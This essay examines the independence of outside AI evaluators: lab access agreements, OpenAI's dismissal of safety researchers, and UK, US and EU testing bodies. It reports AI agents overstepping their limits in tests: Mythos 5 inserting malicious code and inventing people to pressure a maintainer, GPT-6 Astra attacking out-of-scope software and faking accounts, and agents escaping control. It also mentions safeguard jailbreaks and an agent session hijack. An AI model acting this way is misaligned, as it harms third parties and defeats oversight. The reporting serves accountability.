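OpenAI has clearly not provided employee-like access. An employee who had no Slack account and needed clearance to discuss work with most colleagues would struggle to do the job. OpenAI might start cautiously because there are no common standards, but Anthropic had none either when it offered METR much more access a month earlier.

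OpenAI came closer to keeping its promise of editorial independence, at least with Apollo, which can reach its own conclusions and say how redactions weakened them. The promise looks weaker for Transluce, which may not publish results about internal-only models, even though outsiders have no other way to test them.

When Mowshowitz wrote about the agreements on 28 November, he still hoped that OpenAI would use the pilots as a bridge to fuller access. He praised one later step, the company's release of data on how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so the data give outsiders another way to follow OpenAI's progress. But OpenAI released the data voluntarily and could withhold similar data in future.

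### Anthropic's exclusions and a team of six

Anthropic's agreement with METR has its own limits. Without customer data, METR may be unable to check how people misuse Claude or how often safeguards fail in ordinary use. The lack of architectural details may also make it harder for METR to judge whether a new kind of model would be more difficult to monitor. Anthropic has good reasons to protect its customers' privacy and its designs, and METR can at least tell readers that it did not see this information.

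The exclusion of legally privileged material is more troublesome, because it could cover the aftermath of an accident. Companies consult lawyers when something goes badly wrong, so some of the frankest discussions of what happened may be privileged. The exclusion would affect METR most when an incident was serious enough to create legal trouble, though nothing suggests that Anthropic would use lawyers to hide one from METR.

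Some security specialists also doubted that METR had enough people. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thought Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners counted against it, since large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. In his experience, small teams find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and leave the rest unexamined. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, by contrast, called the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week".

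METR's record fits Krell's description. In 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. One person can evidently find a lot, but we can't tell from those findings how secure the untested systems are. Apollo is also sending six people to OpenAI, but they have only four claims to check, while METR's six could in principle look at almost anything that Anthropic's risk teams see.

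A small team can use AI to review more material, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

The size of the team depends on METR's staffing as well as on Anthropic. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers despite its recent fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, so a team of six is more than a fifth of them. Sending six people to each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 36.

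## Dismissals, lawsuits and lost access

OpenAI's new assessors depend on employees willing to talk to them. About six weeks before it announced the November agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including the main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three say the company punished them for pressing for safety or for dealing with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

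Like case reports in medicine, this story and the cases below can reveal a possible danger, but they don't show how common it is and may not establish its cause. A doctor who reports that a patient developed a rash after taking a drug doesn't know how many people took it without trouble, and may not be sure that the drug caused the rash.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on monitoring the reasoning of AI models. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, they led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the chain of thought because it gives people a rare view of how an AI agent makes decisions. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" is named after.

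Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from The Wall Street Journal, gives the fullest account of what happened. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing out fewer of its steps. Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build them, and Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then shared a version without company secrets.

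Greenblatt was also helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Its security team questioned several employees, asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set Signal to delete their messages with Greenblatt automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

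On 8 October the three fired employees published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. The company said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but didn't say what the breach was. It later told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

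| Subject | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Safety advocacy, or work with outside evaluators | Repeated violations of clear policies on sensitive information |
| Confidential information | They never shared any outside the company | They mishandled it |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
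| An executive's inbox | Wang had asked to lose her access, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |
| What it told them | Korbak says he heard no details and got nothing in writing | It keeps individual employment matters private |

The two sides agree on more than the table shows. OpenAI had put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, so nobody disputes that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to embed outside auditors, keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let safety researchers talk openly with outside experts.

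OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or who received it. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source. Greenblatt denies that he leaked confidential information to the publication, and the researchers deny it too. They also say they heard rumours about a shared board memo that OpenAI had never raised with them. Some of the messages that could have settled these questions no longer exist.

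### Retaliation or a leak investigation

Some of the evidence supports the researchers. Korbak had complained inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access, while the vice president responsible for safety research wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. OpenAI fired all three researchers at once, although it seems to have had different concerns about them: contact with outsiders for Korbak and Balesni, and an executive's email for Wang. Privacy may explain why OpenAI told the public so little, but not why it gave the researchers no written reasons. However, a company that expects a lawsuit might avoid putting its reasons in writing.

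Other evidence supports OpenAI. Its investigation began after a news report about one of its most closely guarded secrets, and its security team questioned other people too. The researchers' own letter says that 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", and there is no sign that the company fired them for it. While still at OpenAI, Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what it did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, as quoted in thezvi. An employer also can't check what an employee shared in disappearing messages.

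Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI fired the three safety researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* also quotes him as saying that part of him wishes it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

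The public evidence isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, but the case shows a risk that exists whatever OpenAI's motive was. Anyone looking for the source of a leak is likely to start with employees who talk to outsiders, including those who help evaluators most. Even a fair investigation would therefore put them under more suspicion than colleagues who avoid evaluators, which gives employees a reason not to help.

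### The effect on colleagues and evaluators

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that if OpenAI could suddenly fire people for conduct it had considered normal a month earlier, everyone else would have to guess what was allowed. Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would not dare tell auditors what was really going on.

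These accounts are second-hand, and they come from people in a dispute with the company. The colleagues who contacted Korbak were probably more sympathetic to him than most. Current OpenAI staff had not commented when Mowshowitz wrote about the dismissals. Fear could explain their silence, but people also tend to be discreet about why a colleague lost a job.

METR declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked. It and other evaluators signed an agreement with OpenAI five weeks later, so it had something to lose by taking sides. It may also not have known why OpenAI fired anyone, and an evaluator that comments on a developer's staff disputes would soon look partisan.

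The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That did not happen, although METR got a narrower task than it had proposed. The researchers had also asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. The November agreements provided some, including approved contacts and formal attestations. These rules are clearer than those Korbak says he worked under, when policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written, but they also make informal conversations harder.

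After the dismissals, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Their letter of 29 October also asked exactly what the three dismissed employees had shared and why it justified firing them.

### Earlier cases at OpenAI

OpenAI had faced similar accusations in 2024. That April it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, Futurism reported, citing The Information. It was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

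Aschenbrenner later said on a podcast that he had removed anything sensitive from a planning document and shared it with three outside researchers for comment, and that OpenAI treated this as a leak. He had also sent the board a memo warning that the company's security was too weak, and he said OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for firing him. By his account, the company's other complaints included his conversations with a think tank and a friend about his view that governments would probably take over the most advanced AI projects. He maintained that such conversations were normal at OpenAI, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

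In both 2024 and 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers during a search for leaks, and at least one of them said he had carefully removed secrets from a document before showing it to outside experts. The similarity suggests that consulting outsiders is a lasting risk for OpenAI's safety staff, whatever the company's motive. Mowshowitz adds that the specific reasons Aschenbrenner reported in 2024 for his firing made the company look worse, which may be why it said so little in 2026.

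Exit agreements were another way to keep staff quiet. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, meaning shares in the company's profits that they had already earned. The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not have known why former employees avoided criticising the company.

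Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left, although he estimated that his equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. In the access model, that is a large loss to accept for the right to speak. Some people will accept it, as he did, but he was unusual, and nobody knows how many former employees signed and kept a serious concern to themselves.

Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company released most former employees from their promises and said it would not enforce the agreements, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. In a letter on the U.S. Senate website, a group of senators asked OpenAI to confirm this and to remove any other terms that could punish employees for speaking publicly. In August 2024, Warren and Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman for more information about how OpenAI treated whistleblowers.

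Altman's defence that nobody lost equity doesn't show that the threat was harmless, because the company would have had no need to carry it out if people complied.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed.

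Seven of the 13 signatories gave their names. Every signatory who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, while a current Google DeepMind employee signed openly. This is consistent with preference falsification, in which people hide their real views in public because of social pressure, but the sample is very small.

CASMI's *The Open Letter* criticized the signatories for worrying about a piece of paper instead of warning people about AI's dangers. This is a little unfair, because the signatories' main claim was that such paperwork stopped them from giving those warnings. But the criticism does point to a problem with secrecy. A warning without details is easy to dismiss, and readers couldn't tell whether the signatories were holding back something alarming.

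The 2024 reforms helped people who had left OpenAI much more than those who still worked there. Korbak, Wang and Balesni criticised the company publicly within about a week of leaving, which under the old agreements could have cost them their vested equity.

Other technology companies had similar disputes before AI companies did. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) compares the whistleblowers' letter to the cases of Frances Haugen, who leaked internal research from Meta, and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who says Google fired her. Google said she had resigned. Platformer describes a pattern in which executives gradually lose interest in a safety team, some of its members go public, and the company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation.

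### Outsiders who never had permission

A company can't fire people it doesn't employ, but it can take other things from them. The best-documented examples come from social media.

In 2020, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran a project called the Ad Observatory. Volunteers installed a browser extension that sent the researchers the political advertisements they saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them. In October, a few weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook told the researchers to stop. In August 2021, Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its library of advertisements.

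Facebook said the extension collected people's data without permission and cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator. A senior official at the regulator replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook had reason to worry about privacy after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a firm misused data on tens of millions of Facebook users. But much of the data in dispute was about advertisers, who had paid for people to see their ads. Edelson said Facebook acted within hours of her and McCoy telling the company that they were studying false information about the attack on the US Capitol.

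The researchers designed the Ad Observatory to work without Facebook's cooperation, but they still depended on Facebook for their accounts. Independent testers who use public AI models are in the same position, because the terms of use usually let developers close accounts.

In July 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had published reports saying hate speech was spreading on the platform under its new owner, Elon Musk. X said CCDH had collected data in breach of the platform's terms and cost the company tens of millions of dollars in advertising.

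In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. CCDH had spent almost eight months before the dismissal defending itself against a much richer opponent. A smaller organisation might have withdrawn its reports long before then.

The lawsuit seems to have worried other researchers too. In September 2023, at the request of Reuters, a researchers' association surveyed 167 people who studied social media. Most feared that X might sue them over their findings or use of data. Many had also stopped or changed projects on X, partly because the company had begun charging high prices for data. Price rises can have the same effect on what gets studied as lawsuits, and they are much easier for a company to defend.

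The closest example in AI is from 2025, when OpenAI sent subpoenas, or legal demands for evidence, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Musk, who wanted to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy advocacy group, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home while he was having dinner. In it, OpenAI demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill.

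Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. He said Encode had raised reasonable questions by filing a brief on Musk's side in the case, and that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. This is a plausible reason to ask about Encode's funding, but a less convincing one for requesting messages about a state bill or for subpoenaing the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had not taken part in the lawsuit. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said OpenAI had demanded details of the group's contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees.

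That demand could have harmed people besides Johnston. A former employee who has spoken confidentially to a campaign group has a reason to stop talking to it if the group may have to hand over their messages.

Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, criticised the company over the subpoenas in a public post. He wrote that he was doing so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career".

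### "Independence by permission"

In 2020, while Facebook was trying to stop the Ad Observatory at NYU, it worked with 17 other academics to study how its platforms affected that year's US election. One of the study's two academic leaders, Joshua Tucker, was also at NYU, so Facebook was giving one team at the university exceptional access while sending legal threats to another.

The terms were generous by the standards of AI evaluation. Facebook, which later renamed itself Meta, did not pay the academics. They published their plans for each study in advance and had the final say over the content of their papers. The company could object only on legal or privacy grounds.

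The communication scholar Michael Wagner was an outside observer of the project. In *Independence by Permission*, a 2023 article in Science, he praised the studies as rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that the academics had not been truly independent, writing that "independence by permission is not independence at all". Meta's staff handled the raw data and understood the company's systems much better than the academics did, so Meta influenced what they could study and how.

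Researchers can be honest, unpaid and free to publish, and still study only what their host lets them see. Wagner's verdict concerned this limit, and he did not accuse Meta of suppressing a result.

One of the studies compared Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one. In 2024, other researchers pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the usual feed had contained less misinformation than normal. Academics could not have allowed for this temporary change to the algorithm unless they knew about it.

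Wagner's phrase also describes the AI agreements of November 2026. Apollo can publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes, but OpenAI chose Apollo, the records Apollo sees and the employees it can approach. The phrase does overstate the point, because a permission that is hard to withdraw, covers nearly everything and lets the evaluator describe its limits is worth far more than one the company can cancel at any time.

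### What insiders, evaluators and outsiders can know and lose

| Watchdog | What it can know | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | Internal warnings, plans and managers' decisions | Salary, unvested shares, career and friends |
| Evaluator with access | Unreleased models and whatever records its agreement covers | Future access and influence over the developer |
| Outsider without permission | Released products, public documents and leaks | Accounts, data, sources, time and legal fees |

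Insiders usually know the most about how executives behave, and they also have the most to lose as individuals. If a company shut out METR, METR's work would suffer, but it would still have other developers to assess and its staff would still have jobs, whereas a fired employee may lose most of their income immediately. Outsiders have no access to protect, so they can be the bluntest, but they often know too little to be specific.

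The Hugging Face attack shows how much the knowledge of employees and outside investigators can differ. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The outside investigators' agreement excluded this kind of information about managers' judgement. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it replied to an earlier letter in August.

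Even an outsider with legal power may not learn what insiders know. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its four assessors, California sued the company over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He learned that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but says the company refused to give details of all the incidents.

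No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replies that it has been transparent about the attack, has dealt constructively with the attorney general and will continue to do so, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The three kinds of watchdog also depend on one another. Evaluators need employees to explain what they are looking at, and campaigners and journalists need insiders to tell them what to ask. A company that frightens its staff therefore weakens the other watchdogs, even if it doesn't restrict their access. Whistleblower laws could protect some insiders and a safe harbour could protect some outsiders, but neither would force a company to give an evaluator access again.

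### Why the number of cases is a poor measure of fear

Known cases of retaliation may understate how afraid people are, because when the threat is strong, few people speak out and so few are punished. Suppose that 100 employees at each of two companies know something alarming. The first company fires half of those who go public, so only four do, and two lose their jobs. The second fires a tenth of them, so 40 go public and four lose their jobs. Newspapers would report twice as many dismissals at the second company, although speaking out is much safer there.

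Many penalties also never become public. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements forbade the people who signed them from mentioning that the agreements existed. An evaluator that isn't invited back may never learn why, and a campaigner who drops a project on a lawyer's advice has no dramatic event to report.

But publicized cases can also exaggerate the danger. Journalists report when a company fires a critic, but rarely when a critic keeps their job. People who have lost a job may also believe that their criticism was the cause when it wasn't. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the OpenAI dismissals as a warning about self-policing. That may well be right, but Koch works with whistleblowers and so hears mostly from people in trouble.

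Employees may keep quiet even when the danger is exaggerated, because they act on their own estimate of it, as evaluators do in the access model. Someone at OpenAI who can't tell whether Korbak lost his job for leaking or for talking to METR will reasonably give some weight to the second possibility. A company that fires someone for a good reason but keeps it secret may therefore frighten its staff nearly as much as one that retaliates.

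The House Democrats asked OpenAI whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. A company is unlikely to describe a dismissal that way, so it would be more useful for OpenAI to list everyone it had investigated for mishandling information, what action it took against them, and which of them had previously criticised the company. Evidence that critics received harsher penalties than other employees for similar conduct would point to retaliation much more strongly than any of these individual stories.

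## Evaluators that depend on governments

The government bodies that test AI models in Britain and the United States can't subpoena developers, whereas California's attorney general could subpoena OpenAI. They therefore test what developers agree to show them. They also depend on politicians for their budget, mandate and leadership, so they can lose their work by offending either a developer or their own government.

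In the access model, suppose that publishing a finding adds a 10% chance that the developer will end the evaluator's access and an independent 10% chance that the government will end the evaluator's work. The combined chance of losing future access is then 19%. With *V* = 1 and *d* = 0.8, the evaluator publishes only if the finding is worth more than 0.76, compared with 0.4 if the only risk came from the developer.

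But a government may want its evaluator to speak up. Ministers who gain standing from striking results could lose interest in an institute that never produces any, so staying silent could be riskier for the institute than speaking up. Dependence on a government can make an evaluator more or less critical of developers, and in 2026 the British and American bodies moved in opposite directions.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

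Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. It belongs to the Technology Secretary's department, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, according to Outlook Business' *Fake Identities, Malicious Code*. It has no power to approve or ban a model.

The institute (AISI) is well funded. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts its annual budget at about £66 million, against $10 million for its American counterpart. But it has not always had much time to test models. Charnock and colleagues point out that AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

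In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it more work on crime and national security. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Sunak had wanted it to explore "all the risks", including bias and misinformation, according to McKeon (2025) in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that the institute's work "won't change".

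Kyle was partly right. AISI has since published research on political persuasion and on whether chatbots misinform voters. But if a change of mandate stops an evaluator from studying a subject such as bias, it will have no findings on that subject to publish, even if no one suppresses anything.

Kyle also announced a partnership with Anthropic that day to explore using Claude in public services. Nothing suggests that the two announcements were connected, but the minister in charge of testing Anthropic's models was also hoping to do business with the company.

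### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American body also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026 because Congress had passed none of the bills that would provide it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

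Its first published evaluation, produced jointly with AISI in November 2024, openly described a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that testers got an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give answers that the safeguards should have prevented.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the president's AI Action Plan. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and that the agreements supported testing in classified settings. The Commerce Secretary had also made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, an awkward role for a body that examines the industry.

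The public has learned of some of CAISI's findings from the developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's experts found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that year. By combining them with an attack that hijacks the agent's instructions, the experts could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI presented this as an example of successful cooperation, and it may well have been, but a developer is unlikely to write a similar post about a problem it has refused to fix.

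By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It also had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. In April the administration had fired one director within days of hiring him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

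Some critics worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI attention and money. The Associated Press did not identify any finding that officials had changed. CAISI may have stopped publishing because it had lost staff and lacked a permanent leader. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August.

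Whatever the reason, readers can infer nothing from CAISI's silence about the models it tests.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Act lets the EU AI Office examine general-purpose models without relying on voluntary access. The office can demand documents from the companies that develop them, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an API or to the source code. The European Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the company to restrict or withdraw a model.

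These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how boldly the Office will use them. The Office is part of the Commission, so it still answers to political leaders who also manage Europe's trade relations with the United States. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets. The Office could therefore end up like the New York Fed's bank examiners, who had a right to the data but mostly reported on it in confidence.

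The EU's voluntary code of practice is less demanding than the AI Act's powers suggest. One of its standards for giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access is "best practice". Charnock and colleagues interpret this as black-box access with minimal information. They think such access might be suitable for a minor update to an existing model, but a developer could try to argue that it was enough for a major one.

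| | UK institute | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand access | No | No | Yes, backed by fines |
| Political control | Technology Secretary | Commerce Secretary, with informal reporting to the White House | European Commission |
| Power over a model's release | None | None | The Commission can require restriction or withdrawal |
| Publication in 2026 | Regular, often naming models | Stopped | Enforcement powers began in August |

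### What the UK institute published in 2026

If dependence on voluntary access kept government evaluators quiet, AISI should have avoided embarrassing Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2026 it embarrassed both.

In July AISI was comparing seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing hacking skills. It had given the models internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

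According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents targeted real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

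AISI published this on 4 August, a week after discovering it, and named both models. It also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, had not designed its monitoring to follow the tests in real time, and had set up some of the tasks wrongly, so that they appeared to the agent to be unsolvable within the rules.

AISI's report of the incident is weaker evidence of courage than it looks. The agents had left traces on GitHub, a public platform for sharing code, and AISI had to warn GitHub and the people the agents had targeted, so keeping the incident secret would have been difficult. AISI also shared the blame, which probably made its report easier for the companies to accept. The programmer Simon Willison held the institute responsible, saying it had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison (2026)).

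Anthropic said it was grateful for AISI's leadership, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic left this incident out of its assessment of four similar incidents involving its models and said it planned to assess it separately. AISI published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on 23 October.

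AISI also said it would ask METR for an independent review. METR lists AISI among its supporters, so it would be reviewing a funder. METR has criticised companies whose cooperation it needs and may criticise AISI too, but a reviewer with no connection to AISI would be more convincing.

AISI's September report on GPT-6 Astra is a better test of its independence, because everything happened in a simulation and could have stayed private. Before the model's release, AISI checked whether it would attack software outside the scope of a security test. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time, but Astra's rate was 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI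 rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer.

AISI cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, and that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. Still, no developer wants a government to publish a finding that its newest model breaks the rules more often than the last one.

AISI did not publish the finding before the release, however. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and AISI's report came out on 28 September. Between those dates, the security firm Socket discussed the finding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, so AISI's report added detail and official weight to something already public.

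On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest cyber range in all 12 attempts. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI, which had released the model about two weeks earlier, replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

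TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the prime minister saw the December results before the public did, and before his speech calling for a clear line to keep AI under human control. The findings suited his argument. In April, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall had said that AISI's evaluation of Mythos had made other countries "extremely interested" in working with Britain. For now, British ministers seem to benefit when AISI publishes alarming results. AISI's record shows that an evaluator can rely on voluntary access and still publish such results, but it doesn't show what AISI would do if a finding embarrassed ministers as well as the developer.

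### What AISI leaves out

AISI has become more open about whose models it is describing. In 2024 it published early results under colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers could not tell which company had made each model, according to Longterm Wiki.

AISI listed about 40 blog posts for 2026 by late November. Their titles and summaries name models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese developers, but none from Google, Meta or xAI. AISI does test Google's models, and some of its longer reports may cover them. AISI may have found more to worry about in the models it named, or some agreements may allow less publicity than others. It could clear this up by listing every model it has tested and saying whether it may publish the results.

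The summary of a July post on testing AI companies' internal monitoring does not name any company either. When METR did work on the same subject at OpenAI, the public at least learned which company's monitoring had gaps.

AISI also seldom recommends publicly what anyone should do about its findings. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, found that testers could get past the safeguards of every system they examined. But the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI shares its results with developers, so it may well give them blunter advice in private. The public can't tell whether it has ever urged a company to delay a release, or whether any company followed such advice.

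METR's published work has a similar gap. AISI's gap may be due to constitutional convention as much as timidity, since civil servants usually leave policy to ministers.

### When another government controls access

AISI also depends on a foreign government. In September 2026 Politico, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI said in a letter that month that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

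The evidence suggests that AISI was not being punished for its report on Mythos 5, although Mythos 5.1 came out about a month later. The reported request came from the White House and also covered OpenAI, and Anthropic had excluded every foreign organisation.

On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said weeks of talks with the US government and the companies had helped AISI "retain" its access. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, in ITPro, says instead that AISI had "once again" received access, which implies that it had lost it. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan did not name every model that AISI was testing, so the public still couldn't tell which models it was not testing.

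The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he said anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His government could reduce its dependence on developers by making them give AISI access as a condition of selling in Britain. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, complained that the government's October plans contained "no obligation on AI developers".

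AISI published its report on Astra during this dispute, so any fear it had of losing access to OpenAI's models didn't stop it from publishing.

### Fear of governments among private watchdogs

Private evaluators and campaigners can also depend on officials for contracts, security clearances, visas, tax exemptions or invitations to meetings. This dependence could plausibly keep them quiet, but cases in which it did are hard to find.

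The best-documented fear concerns people inside government. The two former officials who described CAISI's new reporting arrangement to the Associated Press asked not to be named, to avoid "repercussions for current staffers". Like Bauer-Kahan's account of evaluators, this is evidence of pressure but not of how many people give in to it.

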